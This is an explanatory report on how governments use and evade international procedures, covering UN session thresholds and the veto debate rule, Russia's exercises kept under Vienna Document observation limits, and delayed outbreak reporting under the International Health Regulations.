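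Sri Lanka was not a member of the Council, but it had many supporters there and had prepared its own draft resolution. In the draft, the Council welcomed the end of the war and the "liberation" of civilians whom the Tigers had held hostage. It condemned the Tigers' attacks on civilians, commended the government's help for displaced people and stressed the principle of non-interference. It did not ask for an investigation. When Germany tried to amend the draft, Cuba moved to close the debate, and the Council agreed. The Council then adopted the resolution by 29 votes to 12, with 6 abstentions.

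All 12 votes against the resolution came from the 17 members that had asked for the session. The other five abstained or voted for it, so the group lost support between the request and the vote.

This could happen because it takes only 16 members to open a session, while passing a resolution takes a majority of those voting, which is 24 if all 47 members vote for or against. A caller with 17 supporters can therefore put a government on the agenda, but that government's allies may then write the resolution that passes. Callers with a majority run less risk of this. In May 2021, supporters of a commission of inquiry on Israel and the Palestinian territories won by 24 votes to 9, with 14 abstentions.

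The gap between the thresholds for calling a session and for adopting a text discourages some callers more than others. A government that wants an investigation risks ending up with a text that praises the accused, which is worse than no text. But the prospect of defeat does little to deter the kind of misuse that Russia's opponents complained of in Geneva, because a government that wants only a platform can ignore the vote.

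Requiring 24 signatures would have prevented Germany's defeat, but also the public hearing. The session's outcome was temporary. In 2011 a panel advising the UN Secretary-General found credible allegations of war crimes by both sides and recommended that the Council reconsider its resolution. In 2012 the Council pressed Sri Lanka on accountability, and in 2014 it asked the High Commissioner's office to investigate. But for almost three years the government could quote the favourable text as a UN endorsement, while evidence and witnesses became harder to find.

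Callers are more successful when more than one bloc supports them. The session due on 7 December 2026 concerns the Rohingya and follows a ruling by the International Court of Justice that Myanmar violated the Genocide Convention. Pakistan requested the session on behalf of the OIC, with backing from the European Union. According to Anadolu's *UN Human Rights Council to hold special session on Rohingya*, 25 members, more than half the Council, had signed the request by 5 December.

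### A vote on whether to meet

Any of the Security Council's 15 members can request a meeting, and most requests go through without a vote. But if another member objects when the Council comes to adopt its agenda, the meeting needs nine votes, or 60% of the members. This is a procedural matter under Article 27 of the UN Charter, so permanent members can't veto it.

The United States asked for an open meeting on 31 January 2022 about the Russian troops massed near Ukraine's borders. Russia objected and called for a vote. Ten members voted to hold the meeting, only one more than the required nine. Russia and China voted against, and Gabon, India and Kenya abstained. Russia could not veto the meeting because the vote was procedural. Its troop movements were discussed in public, and it invaded Ukraine 24 days later. In the earlier table's terms, this was a justified alarm that the accused state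 had tried to present as a false one.

In March 2018 the same rule blocked a formal meeting where the High Commissioner for Human Rights was to brief members on Syria. Russia objected to the briefing. Eight members voted for it, one too few, while four voted against and three abstained. The High Commissioner had to speak to members at an informal gathering instead.

Neither result depended on how strong the evidence was. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against, so governments that would rather not take sides can block a meeting without opposing it. The vote is also held only when somebody objects, and Russia's own meetings on the Ukrainian laboratories went ahead that spring. Such a vote can stop a state with very little support from calling a meeting, but it will also stop a well-founded request against a state that enough members are reluctant to offend.

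### Meeting after every veto

General Assembly resolution 76/262, adopted in April 2022, requires an Assembly debate after each veto, so no one has to call for one. Just Security (2023), an online law and policy journal, traces the idea to growing frustration with vetoes, including those that blocked action on atrocities, and to the Security Council's failure to respond to Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

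United Nations University's *The Veto Initiative* (2024, updated August 2026) lists 20 occasions on which permanent members had used the veto since the resolution passed. Fourteen led to an automatic debate, and emergency special sessions dealt with the other six. That autumn, China and Russia vetoed a panel of experts on sanctions against Iran, which the Assembly debated on 1 October, and Russia vetoed a draft on Western Sahara on 30 October. With these two, the totals were 22 vetoes and 16 debates by mid-November 2026.

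| Who cast the veto | Vetoes | Automatic debates |
|---|---|---|
| Russia alone | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 8 | 4 |
| China and Russia together | 5 | 4 |
| **Total** | **22** | **16** |

Other sources give different totals. Delegates at the Assembly's annual discussion of the veto in November 2025 spoke of 17 vetoes and 17 meetings, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Delegates Demand Overhaul of Security Council Veto* (2025). Baerbock (2026), in *PGA Remarks at the General Assembly on the use of the veto*, called the April 2026 debate the 21st meeting under the initiative. The university's list is easier to check because it gives the date, draft and vetoing state for each case.

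The rule has prevented selective calling. The United States co-sponsored the resolution, and the Assembly has since debated US vetoes as well as Russian and Chinese ones. Because the debates are automatic, nobody had to collect signatures against a powerful state, and no state could protect an ally by declining to sign. Half of the US vetoes led to no automatic debate, but only because the Assembly discussed them in an emergency special session instead.

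The subjects are still uneven. Five of the 16 debates, or 31%, arose from drafts on Gaza or Palestinian membership of the UN, as did 10 of the 22 vetoes. That share of debates is larger than Israel's share of the Human Rights Council's special sessions, even though no bloc chose the topics. A high count for one conflict is therefore not enough to prove bias in how meetings are called. But the comparison doesn't prove that the Human Rights Council has been fair, because the automatic rule covers only conflicts in which a permanent member protects a side, and most of the period overlapped with a war in Gaza.

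The automatic rule still leaves states discretion at earlier steps, because a debate requires a veto and a veto requires somebody to put a draft to the vote. Council members can force a debate by pressing a draft they know will be vetoed. A permanent member can avoid one by signalling in advance that it would veto, so that the sponsors give up. Gaston's *General Assembly Engagement on Peace and Security in the 80th Session* (2026) lists serious crises of the preceding year that the Assembly did not take up, among them the US military intervention in Venezuela, fighting between Afghanistan and Pakistan, and the spread of extremist violence in Mali and Burkina Faso. For most of the crises on her list, the Security Council passed no resolution and no permanent member cast a veto, so the automatic rule never applied.

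### Do the debates achieve anything?

None of the 14 debates up to August 2026 led the Assembly to adopt a resolution. Forty-three delegations spoke on 1 October 2025 after a US veto on Gaza, according to the United Nations' *Summary of the 15th plenary meeting of the General Assembly* (2025). After the veto of a draft on shipping in the Strait of Hormuz in April 2026, the Assembly's president invited members to put forward resolutions. Gaston notes that delegates had made several proposals the Assembly could have adopted, such as asking the Secretary-General to send envoys. She suggests that the Assembly was partly responsible for the "missed opportunity" some delegates saw in the veto.

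By contrast, the Assembly has adopted resolutions in emergency special sessions, including two on Ukraine in the year to September 2026. One likely reason is that members reopen those sessions when they have a draft resolution to offer, whereas an automatic debate takes place whether or not anyone has one. But the comparison exaggerates the difference, because members tend to reopen an emergency session when they expect to win a vote.

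The debates have not visibly deterred vetoes. Security Council Report (2026), from an independent research organisation, counts seven vetoed drafts in 2024, the most since 1986, and four vetoes in 2025. Relations among the major powers were worsening at the same time, so it is unknown how many vetoes there would have been without the rule.

The rule does provide a public explanation to the whole membership. The United States took part in the October 2025 debate. A year later China's deputy ambassador defended the veto on the Iran panel by blaming the American withdrawal from the 2015 nuclear deal and two rounds of US strikes, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026). At the annual discussion in 2025 Liechtenstein's delegate, speaking for a group of states, said the debates had shown that a veto was not the "end of the conversation".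 Others complained that the debates had little tangible impact. Since 2025 the Assembly has asked its president to add recommendations to the summary of each debate, but it has no duty to act on them.

The debate on Western Sahara fits the pattern. Russia's veto ended a 35-year-old peacekeeping mission there. The Assembly discussed the veto on 10 and 11 November 2026, and 14 delegations spoke on the second day. According to *La Asamblea General deja sin concluir el debate sobre el veto ruso* (No te olvides del Sahara Occidental, 2026), from a site that campaigns on the territory, the meeting then broke off with speakers still waiting and no date for resuming. Six days later, when the mission was already closing down, Gaston (2026) argued in *Beyond the Veto* that the Assembly could use its own powers to preserve some of the mission's work, such as monitoring the ceasefire line.

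## How do states keep an activity just below a reporting threshold?

A state casts a Security Council veto in public, so nobody can dispute that the General Assembly must debate it. Many other rules depend on a number that only the reporting party knows for certain, and a government that wants to avoid attention can keep that number low or misstate it. A well-documented example is the Vienna Document of 2011, a military transparency agreement among the 57 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which include Russia, Ukraine and the United States. The agreement is a political commitment rather than a treaty.

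Under the document, a state must notify the others 42 days before an exercise of 9,000 or more troops, and invite them to send observers if the number reaches 13,000. The amount of equipment can also trigger an invitation. *Zapad 2021 and Russia's Potential for Warfighting* (Norberg and Simpson, 2021) gives the levels as 300 tanks, 500 armoured vehicles or 250 large artillery pieces. The limits apply to forces under a single "operational command". They cover land forces but not naval or air force personnel, and in Russia they apply only west of the Ural Mountains.

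When an exercise reaches 13,000 troops, foreign officers come to observe it. They attend briefings, talk to soldiers and fly over the training grounds. A government that dislikes this scrutiny has a reason to keep its exercises just below the threshold, or to make them appear so. It would have the same reason if crossing a threshold triggered an emergency meeting, or a duty to report AI models trained with more than a set amount of computing power.

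*Beyond Zapad 2017* (Litzenberger, 2017) suggests that Russia might dislike observers because secrecy keeps Western governments guessing about its intentions and lets the army show off new weapons without revealing their flaws. During the 2017 exercise, a Russian helicopter accidentally fired at spectators.

### Zapad 2017

Russia and Belarus hold a joint exercise called Zapad ("West") every four years. For the one on 14–20 September 2017, they declared 12,700 troops, 300 below the threshold for inviting observers. According to OSW, a Polish research centre, 10,200 of these were in Belarus (7,200 Belarusians and about 3,000 Russians) and the other 2,500 were Russians in Russia. The declared equipment was also below each limit, at 250 tanks, 430 other armoured vehicles and 200 artillery pieces.

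Belarus notified the OSCE of the exercise. According to an article published by NATO, Russia did not, arguing that only a small part of it would take place on Russian territory. Other governments and analysts thought the true total was several times higher.

| Source of the estimate | When | Troops |
|---|---|---|
| Russia and Belarus | Before | 12,700 |
| Igor Sutyagin, a British-based analyst | Before | 65,000–70,000 |
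| Polish General Staff | Before | about 100,000 |
| Lithuania | Before | 140,000 |
| Ukraine | Before | 240,000 |
| Commander of the US Army in Europe | After | more than 40,000 |
| Michael Kofman, an American analyst | After | up to 45,000 |
| Igor Sutyagin, revised | After | 48,000 |
| NATO's article | After | 60,000–70,000 |

Sutyagin set out his calculation in *Zapad-2017* (2017), a two-part analysis for the Royal United Services Institute in London. He started from the equipment declared for Russian territory, which matched that of two regiments and a reconnaissance battalion. Those units have about 4,700 soldiers, not the declared 2,500. Adding the 10,200 in Belarus gave at least 14,900, already above the threshold. He then added some 41,000 undeclared troops from two army corps and the airborne forces. He also expected more to arrive in Belarus by train, because the Russian Defence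 Ministry had ordered 4,162 railway wagons.

Some of these assumptions proved wrong. Kofman (2017) reports in *What actually happened during Zapad 2017* that the army seems to have used far fewer wagons than it ordered, and that the airborne divisions sent perhaps four or five battalions between them. Sutyagin's revised figure of 48,000 included about 23,000 in the official exercise areas. Kofman's figure is slightly lower, mainly because he leaves out drills in the Russian Far East and at bases abroad.

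Officials kept using the figure of 100,000 troops for longer than the evidence justified. Germany's defence minister and NATO's Secretary General both used it before the exercise. *NATO Challenges Russia on Scope of War Games* (Nordwall, 2017) reports that in late October NATO still maintained that nearly 100,000 troops had taken part. Russia's ambassador to NATO, Alexander Grushko, replied that NATO was counting "all the military activities that took place in the Russian Federation".

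Grushko had a point about the highest figures. The analyst Nicholas Myers counted at least 261 exercises that the Russian Defence Ministry reported in September (*The Other Russian Military Exercises of Fall 2017*, The National Interest). All the activities officially reported in Russia and Belarus over the period had nearly 150,000 participants in total, counting some soldiers more than once. In *Russia Hit Multiple Targets with Zapad-2017*, Giles (2018) found no visible basis for the figure of 100,000 and argued that combining exercises in the same way would turn many small, unrelated NATO exercises into one enormous one.

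But some of the other drills seem to have been part of Zapad. Myers found that many of them took place at the same time and followed the same scenario, and that including these brings the total to around 40,000. He thinks 12,700 is probably accurate for the exercise officially called Zapad. Kofman describes the General Staff setting up a battle space 600 kilometres wide under a single joint command, which makes it hard to believe that the units were training separately. After the exercise, the commander of Russia's land forces told an interviewer that Russia had "displayed only part of the exercise".

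Jamestown Foundation's *Zapad 2017* calls the figure of 100,000 "massively exaggerated" and Russia's claim to have stayed below 13,000 "certainly false". The first judgement is sound, but the second is only probably right, because the outside totals may include sailors and air crews whom the Vienna Document does not count. Tennis (2017), in *Russia Showcases Military Capabilities*, reports that Western governments conceded the number was probably closer to the official figure than to 100,000, which would be true even if it was 45,000.

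Chatham House's *Five Things to Know About the Zapad-2017 Military Exercise* (2017) notes that the inflated estimates also let the Kremlin claim credibly that the West had overreacted.

### Splitting, omission and surprise

Splitting works because the thresholds apply to each exercise separately. A government with 40,000 troops to train can avoid observers by declaring four exercises of 10,000, and can avoid notification as well by declaring five of 8,000. Sutyagin says in the second part of RUSI's *Zapad-2017* that Russia did this in 2009, when it presented one autumn exercise as three separate ones, called Zapad, Ladoga and Kavkaz.

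The document makes splitting easier because it does not specify how senior an "operational command" must be. Norberg and Simpson therefore think the Russian ministry could treat each army, or even each division, as a separate command. In late 2014 Russia also gave its Northern Fleet its own command. According to NATO's article, this administratively separated major parts of Russia's western exercises.

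A government can also split an exercise by date. The threshold applies to the number of troops involved at any one time, so units that train one after another may never reach it. Litzenberger reports that signs along Belarus's western border warned residents to stay away between early August and the end of September 2017, although the official exercise lasted a week.

States also leave forces out of the declared total. Before Zapad 2017, the commander of Russia's airborne troops said that his headquarters and three divisions would take part, but the declaration did not mention them. Sutyagin put these units at 19,000 or more soldiers, enough on their own to require observers. Only a few battalions came, so the omission was smaller than Sutyagin feared. The rules allow some omissions, such as ships' crews. Others depend on a claim that a unit training nearby is unrelated to the main exercise,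 which outsiders can rarely check.

The third technique uses an exemption for exercises that surprise the troops themselves. The document doesn't require advance notice of these exercises, because 42 days' notice would spoil a test of whether units can respond to a sudden order. It requires observers only if the exercise lasts more than 72 hours.

Russia used this exemption in February 2014, as its forces were taking over Crimea. The Russian analyst Aleksandr Golts describes the episode in *Rehearsals for war*, published by the European Council on Foreign Relations. President Vladimir Putin ordered a surprise inspection, and the defence minister said it covered 150,000 soldiers. His deputy then said that only 38,000 fell under the Vienna Document, and "for just 72 hours". Russia declared the inspection over on 3 March, but troops stayed near the Ukrainian border, officially on separate unit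 exercises that were each too small to require observers. Russia thus combined the exemption with splitting, and other states missed the chance to observe the force when they most needed to.

Russia has often held surprise exercises. Its chief of staff, Valery Gerasimov, reported 24 large ones by November 2017, while The Strategist's *Zapad 2017* (2017) gives 43 since 2013, a total that may include smaller ones. Norberg and Simpson found that surprise inspections regularly came just before the main annual exercise, and think the army used them to assemble its forces. If so, commanders had planned the inspections months ahead, even if the soldiers did not know.

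### What happened at Kavkaz 2016

The sources disagree about how many people took part in Kavkaz ("Caucasus") 2016, an exercise in southern Russia with a declared strength of 12,500. Sutyagin writes that Russia later admitted to 222,000, but he gives no source. TASS (2016), the Russian state news agency, quoted Gerasimov as saying more than 120,000 had taken part. NATO's article also uses 120,000, as do Norberg and Simpson, so the 222,000 figure should be set aside unless evidence for it appears.

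Even Gerasimov's total of 120,000 is not directly comparable with the threshold of 13,000, because it included civilians from government ministries and the central bank and covered three military districts at different times. He said that no more than 12,500 troops had been active at once in the Southern Military District. Counting only the troops active at one time is correct under the document, but limiting the count to one district is harder to defend, because he had just described activity in all three as stages of the same exercise.

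The surprise inspection that preceded Kavkaz 2016 had a declared strength of 8,000, 1,000 below the notification threshold. The National Interest (2016) reports that Russia told foreign military attachés about it anyway.

### From Kavkaz 2020 to Zapad 2025

By 2020 Russia was openly announcing a large total while declaring that only a small part of it counted. TASS reported Russia's statement that about 80,000 people would take part in the Kavkaz 2020 exercise, but no more than 12,900 in "episodes covered by the Vienna Document". Early in 2022 the Russian ambassador in Minsk similarly said that troops arriving in Belarus for another exercise were within the document's limit, "so there is nothing to worry about", according to The National Interest's *Russia Claims Its Military Drills Don't Violate the Vienna Document*. Russia invaded Ukraine that February, partly from Belarus.

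For Zapad 2025, Belarus first announced that about 13,000 troops would exercise near the borders of NATO countries. It then moved the drills inland and halved the number of troops, according to Chatham House's *Zapad 2025* (2025). Jamestown Foundation's *Belarus Downsizes Zapad 2025 to Reduce Escalation Risks* noted that 7,000–8,000 troops might fall below both Vienna Document thresholds. Belarus nevertheless invited observers from every participating state, including Ukraine, and American officers attended.

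AFP's *Putin says 100,000 troops take part in Belarus-Russia drills* (2025) reports that Putin visited the exercise in Russia on its last day, 16 September, and announced that 100,000 troops were taking part. Arms Control Association's *Belarus, Russia Practice Nuclear Operations* reports that a Lithuanian deputy defence minister had estimated 30,000 in August. Lithuania's State Security Department later judged that Putin had very probably exaggerated the number several times over to look strong. In 2017 Western officials had used the same figure of 100,000, and Russia had rejected it. Russia had reasons to give a low number under the document and a high one to impress its rivals, so neither is good evidence of how many soldiers took part.

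### How evasion shows in data

One declared exercise of 12,700 troops proves little, since some exercises really are that size, but a large set of declarations can reveal more. If governments ignored the threshold, the number of exercises should change gradually from one size band to the next. An analyst can fit a smooth curve to the counts in bands well away from the threshold and use it to predict how many exercises should fall just below it.

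Suppose the curve predicts 10 reports of between 12,000 and 12,999 troops, and the analyst finds 22. The excess is 12 reports, or 120% of the expected number. If the prediction is right and the reports are independent, chance alone would produce 22 or more only about 7 times in 10,000. A shortage of reports just above 13,000 would strengthen the case by suggesting that exercises of that size had moved into the lower band. Splitting produces a different pattern, because one exercise of 36,000 troops becomes three reports of 12,000.

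The excess still doesn't show which reports are false. About 10 of the 22 would have been there anyway, and nothing in the data distinguishes them from the other 12. Some of those 12 may also be honest. A government might cut an exercise from 14,000 troops to 12,500 to avoid the trouble of hosting observers, then report the new size accurately. Army units also come in standard sizes, so three brigades of 4,000 make 12,000 regardless of the threshold. Investigators need independent evidence, such as satellite images or railway records, to find out whether a particular report is false.

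Russia holds too few large annual exercises for the full test, but half of them take place where the observation rule does not apply, which allows a rough comparison. The figures below are the ministry's own, collected by Norberg and Simpson, with the portion covered in 2020 added.

| Western and southern Russia | Declared troops | Central and eastern Russia | Declared troops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kavkaz 2012 | 8,000 | Vostok 2010 | 20,000 |
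| Zapad 2013 | 11,920 | Tsentr 2011 | 12,000 |
| Kavkaz 2016 | 12,500 | Vostok 2014 | 155,000 |
| Zapad 2017 | 12,700 | Tsentr 2015 | 95,000 |
| Kavkaz 2020 | 79,500 (12,900 covered) | Vostok 2018 | 300,000 |
| | | Tsentr 2019 | 128,000 |

Every figure declared under the document for the west and south is below 13,000, and the last four rise towards that number. In the centre and east, five of the six figures are above 13,000. Norberg and Simpson argue that an army of about 900,000 has much the same training needs in both halves of the country, so it is unlikely to exercise at a fraction of its capacity in one of them.

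The real contrast is probably smaller than in the table, because the eastern figures may be inflated. Golts noticed that the ministry first said a surprise inspection in the east in 2013 involved 160,000 soldiers but only about 1,000 tanks and other armoured vehicles. It later raised the equipment figure to an amount that he thinks the railways could not have moved in time. He suspects that most of the soldiers never left their bases.

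NATO officials told Litzenberger that Russia had declared every exercise since 1991 to be below 13,000 troops. This is striking for the largest armed forces in Europe. But two of his examples, Vostok 2014 and Tsentr 2015, were outside the area covered by the rules, according to NATO's article, so Russia had no duty to invite observers to them, however large they were.

### Closing the gap

Changing the Vienna Document requires every participating state to agree, and Russia has opposed tighter rules. PIR Center (2022), a Russian think tank, says a revision should take account of Russia's interests. It proposes that the document cover naval forces, require more information on troops that rotate through other countries, and allow inspections of American missile defence bases in Europe. It also says Russia could meet some Western concerns without a revision by being more open about surprise inspections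 and allowing full observation of major exercises.

Splitting exercises would be harder if states had to count related activities together. A rule could treat exercises as one if they overlapped in time and shared a scenario or a senior headquarters. Under such a rule, much of the activity around Zapad 2017 would have counted. Deciding which activities are related is difficult, however. Outsiders can check dates and distances, but those would also link unrelated drills held in the same season. A shared scenario is a better sign, but the documents that prove it are secret. The rule would also bind Western countries, which held exercises of similar or larger size in Poland and Sweden at the time of Zapad 2017. As a compromise, the rule could presume that overlapping exercises are related unless the state holding them shows otherwise, though a state might have to reveal military plans to do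 so.

Using several measures at once makes a false declaration harder to keep consistent. Sutyagin could challenge the troop figure in 2017 only because Russia had also declared its tanks and guns. But a determined government can stay below every limit. At Kavkaz 2020 Russia declared up to 450 armoured vehicles and 200 artillery pieces. TASS's *Russian Army's anti-coronavirus measures helped hold Kavkaz-2020 drills* puts the declared number of tanks at 250, while dfnc.ru's *Results of the KAVKAZ-2020 Strategic Exercise* puts it at 280. Splitting an exercise can also keep each part below every limit, because dividing the troops divides their equipment too.

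Governments have lowered the thresholds before. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 required early notice only of exercises with 25,000 or more personnel, according to the OSCE. The OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *Parliamentary measure aims to modernize sharing of military information* (2012) announced a resolution calling for further cuts. A lower threshold makes splitting a large exercise more awkward. A state with 40,000 troops needs four exercises to keep each below 13,000 but nine to keep each below 5,000, and it is harder to argue that nine neighbouring exercises are unrelated. However, governments would have to give notice of many more routine exercises and host observers at them, and most of that work would fall on those that report honestly. Evaders could also keep their exercises just below the new threshold.

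Another possibility is to keep the threshold secret so that states can't aim just below it. This can't work for a duty to notify, since a government has to know when the duty applies, but it could work for audits. States would report every exercise above some low, published level, and an independent office would investigate those that passed a higher, confidential level, along with a random sample of the rest. The parties would have to trust that office not to leak the confidential level or adjust it to target a particular country. A government under investigation would probably claim that the office had adjusted the level to target it.

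If inspections don't depend on a threshold, a state can't avoid them by declaring a number below it. The Vienna Document already lets a state inspect an area of another state where it suspects a notifiable activity, but no state has to accept more than three such inspections a year. A small team in one area can't establish whether troops elsewhere belong to the same exercise. During Kavkaz 2020, German and Danish inspectors visited and three countries took part in observation flights under the Open Skies Treaty, which Russia has since left. The Russian defence minister then cited the visits and flights as confirmation that the whole exercise had complied with the limits.

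## Why do governments delay reporting an emergency?

Russia could cite a number to defend its declaration for Zapad 2017, but a health ministry facing an unexplained outbreak has to judge whether it must report. The International Health Regulations, which have 197 parties, require a government to notify WHO of any event on its territory that may amount to a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). If the government delays, the head of WHO may not learn of the event in time to convene an Emergency Committee.

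### Four questions

Under the decision chart in Annex 2 of the Regulations, governments must always report unexpected cases of four diseases: smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, and severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS). For other events of potential international concern, officials answer four questions and must notify WHO if at least two answers are yes. The examples in the second column below come from WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), which includes the full text of the rules. The third column lists ways a reluctant government could avoid answering yes.

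| Question | Grounds for "yes" | A way to reach "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Is the public health impact serious? | Many cases for the place and time, infected health workers, a need for outside help | Count only cases that a laboratory has confirmed |
| Is the event unusual or unexpected? | An unknown cause, or illness more severe than expected | Attribute the cases to a familiar disease |
| Is there a significant risk of international spread? | Links to cases abroad, or a patient who recently travelled | Do not trace patients' journeys and contacts |
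| Is there a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions? | Restrictions after similar events, or enquiries from foreign officials or media | Keep the event out of the news |

Under the fourth question, expecting restrictions strengthens a government's duty to report, but it also gives the government more reason not to.

Officials who answer "yes" to fewer than two of the four questions reach a box marked "Not notified at this stage", which tells them to reassess when they know more. Suppose eight people in one city have pneumonia, nobody has died and doctors suspect influenza. If nobody has asked where the patients travelled and no foreign journalist has heard of them, officials can answer "no" four times without telling an obvious lie. Some governments in that position are honestly uncertain, and outsiders can't easily tell them apart from those that would rather not know.

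The time limits also leave room for delay. A government must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event. Under Annex 1, national authorities should be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours, and *Assessment of Public Health Events through International Health Regulations, United States, 2007–2011* summarises the two limits as 72 hours from detection. But the 48-hour limit is in a list of capacities that countries must build, not in the article on notification, and it does not cover the time a report takes to travel from a local clinic to the capital. Russia, Malaysia, India, the United States and New Zealand proposed putting a 48-hour limit in that article (WHO, 2023), but the parties left it out of the text they adopted in 2024.

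### What a prompt report costs

The countries that benefit most from a prompt report also largely decide how much trade and tourism the reporting country loses. WHO can advise them to keep their borders open, but Worsnop's *Provoking Barriers* (2017) found that close to 25% of states imposed trade or travel barriers against its recommendations during the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic, and again during the 2014 Ebola outbreak. Worsnop argues that governments cannot credibly promise in advance not to impose barriers, so a country with an outbreak has to expect them if it reports. She also argues that declaring a PHEIC can itself provoke barriers.

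Some countries have more to fear than others. Ge (2025), in *Empowered by Information*, models a government that knows it has a severe outbreak, which will do damage of 1 if it gets no outside help. If it reports, other countries send help worth m and impose bans that cost it b. Reporting therefore leaves it with a loss of 1 − m + b, which is less than 1 only if m is greater than b. The responses depend on α, a measure from 0 to 1 of how closely the country is tied to the powerful states that respond:

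**m = (1 + α) / γ and b = (1 − α) / λ**

γ and λ reflect how burdensome help and bans are for the responding states. Bans are less burdensome for them, so λ is smaller. Suppose γ is 2 and λ is 1. A country with no ties (α = 0) gains 0.5 from help and loses 1 from bans, so its total loss is 1.5 if it reports and 1 if it keeps quiet. A country with α = 0.5 gets more help (0.75) and milder bans (0.5), so reporting reduces its loss to 0.75. The break-even point is α = 1/3.

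Ge also found that during the COVID-19 pandemic, governments imposed stricter travel bans on countries with which they disagreed politically. Economic ties and distance had no prominent effect.

The model covers severe outbreaks, and routine reports probably do much less harm to the country making them. By December 2011, the United States had reported 24 events that WHO posted on a secure website for governments. Half concerned influenza, and the others included contaminated medicine and an oil spill.

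### China and SARS, South Africa and Omicron

The first known cases of SARS appeared in southern China on 16 November 2002. Eleven days later, a Canadian-run system that scans online news alerted WHO to a possible influenza outbreak there. According to Ge, the Chinese government dismissed WHO's first request for information. WHO asked again on 10 February 2003, after reports in the Hong Kong media. The next day, 87 days after the outbreak began, China reported 300 cases and 5 deaths and stressed that it had the disease under control.

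Later that month an infected doctor travelled from Guangzhou to Hong Kong and passed the virus to other travellers. WHO issued a global alert on 12 March. *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags* reports that the outbreak eventually infected more than 8,000 people in 29 countries and cost the world economy $30–100 billion.

Part of the delay was innocent, because doctors were facing a new disease. China also had no duty to notify, because the rules then in force covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. But the newness of the disease does not explain why the government turned away WHO's questions, or why Beijing's official count jumped from 37 cases to 339 in April, when China dismissed its health minister and the city's mayor. *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations* attributes the early secrecy to fear of harming the economy and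 foreign trade.

South Africa reported promptly in November 2021, when its scientists found an unusual variant of the COVID-19 virus in samples from that month. The government notified WHO on 24 November and announced the variant publicly the next day. Britain suspended flights from six southern African countries on 26 November, the day WHO named the variant Omicron. The European Union and the United States restricted travel from the region within days. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans punished the country for its skill in detecting variants.

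Omicron was already in Europe when South Africa announced the variant. Dutch laboratories found it in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, before the announcement. WHO advised against blanket travel bans on 30 November, but the American restrictions lasted until the end of December.

The countries that imposed the bans had some reason to do so. Nobody yet knew how dangerous Omicron was, and Ge cites research that border restrictions can help contain a disease in its early stages. Promises of restraint are also hard to believe for this reason, since a government may have good grounds to close its border just when another country has reported.

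South Africa reported the variant promptly despite the harm from travel bans, but this doesn't show that such harm has no effect on reporting. Its scientists routinely shared genetic sequences with colleagues abroad, so the government could hardly have kept the variant secret for long. It is harder to establish whether the bans made other governments slower to report, because researchers can't measure the delay when a government successfully conceals an outbreak.

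### Unable or unwilling?

A government may report an outbreak late because nobody recognised it sooner, rather than because it is hiding something. For outbreaks between 1996 and 2009, the median time from the start of the outbreak was 23 days to discovery and 32 days to the first public announcement, so much of the usual delay came before discovery. *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*, which draws on the experience of field epidemiologists, says that delays persist at various levels of the reporting chain and that local delays at the start of COVID-19 set back the global response by several weeks.

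Governments may report an outbreak late because weak surveillance delays its detection, or because they want to avoid the economic and political harm a report can bring. Policy has concentrated on the first problem, by improving laboratories and surveillance. Worsnop (2019), in *Concealing Disease*, compared the two explanations using a dataset that codes how promptly states reported outbreaks from 1996 to 2014. If weak surveillance were the only cause of delay, the economic and political harm would not affect when states report. She found evidence that unwillingness also delays reports, and concludes that better surveillance is critical but may not be enough unless policy also reduces that harm.

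A dataset of this kind can't show motives directly. It also leaves out any outbreak that a government hid successfully, so it may understate how common concealment is. Still, research on openness supports the same conclusion. *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags* links the internet and a free press to faster reporting, though a free press may help officials discover outbreaks as well as stop cover-ups.

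### Using unofficial sources

Before 2007, WHO could collect rumours of an outbreak but could not alert other countries without the affected government's consent. Under the revised Regulations, it can act on news reports, doctors' messages and other unofficial sources. It must first ask the government to verify the information, and the government has 24 hours to send at least an initial reply and any available information. WHO then offers to help assess the risk. If the government refuses and the risk is large enough, WHO can tell the other parties what it knows. Other states must also report imported cases within 24 hours of finding them, as far as practicable.

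In Ge's model, the country with no ties lost 1 by concealing its outbreak and 1.5 by reporting it. If WHO is going to publish anyway, the country gets the same bans and the same help either way, but silence also slightly damages its reputation, so reporting becomes the slightly better choice.

Ge tested this prediction on the outbreak notices that WHO published for 151 countries between 1996 and 2019, measuring political isolation by how far a country's UN General Assembly votes were from those of the United States. After the reform, isolated countries had more notices relative to the others. Each extra unit of distance was associated with an increase of about 8% in the number of notices plus one in the simplest analysis, and 38% in the fullest. The direction is consistent, but the size depends on the statistical model. Ge dates the reform from 2005, when governments adopted it, rather than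 2007, when it took effect, because governments had already learned from SARS that WHO might publish without their consent.

More notices could mean only that WHO was publishing more without governments' help, so Ge removed the notices that showed no sign of government cooperation, and the result held. *Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks* offers some independent support. It compared WHO's reports with those on ProMED-mail, an unofficial email service for news of outbreaks, and found that the time gap between them narrowed with the adoption of the new rules. But the gap had already fallen sharply in 2003, the year of SARS, which may have distorted the result.

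Governments have not always met the 24-hour limit. On 31 December 2019 WHO staff noticed a cluster of pneumonia in Wuhan in public sources. WHO asked China about it the next day, and China sent information on 3 January.

WHO also has reasons to publish over a government's objections only sparingly. It needs a government's permission to send investigators, and China refused such a request during SARS. If WHO publishes anyway, it may lose that government's cooperation when it most needs it. Unofficial sources are also weakest where journalists and doctors cannot speak freely.

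The Regulations partly protect governments that report an event. WHO generally may not share what they report with other countries until certain conditions are met, such as confirmed international spread or a declared PHEIC. This reduces the immediate harm to a government from reporting an event that turns out to be minor, but it does little to reassure a country with a serious outbreak.

### A release that nobody acknowledged

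Independent monitoring can detect an emergency without help from the government responsible. In early October 2017, stations across Europe began detecting ruthenium-106, a radioactive by-product of nuclear fission, but no country had announced a release. Olivier Masson, of the French nuclear safety institute IRSN, and an international team later combined more than 1,300 measurements with weather data. They traced the cloud to the southern Urals, where Russia's Mayak plant reprocesses spent nuclear fuel, and estimated the release at about 250 terabecquerels.

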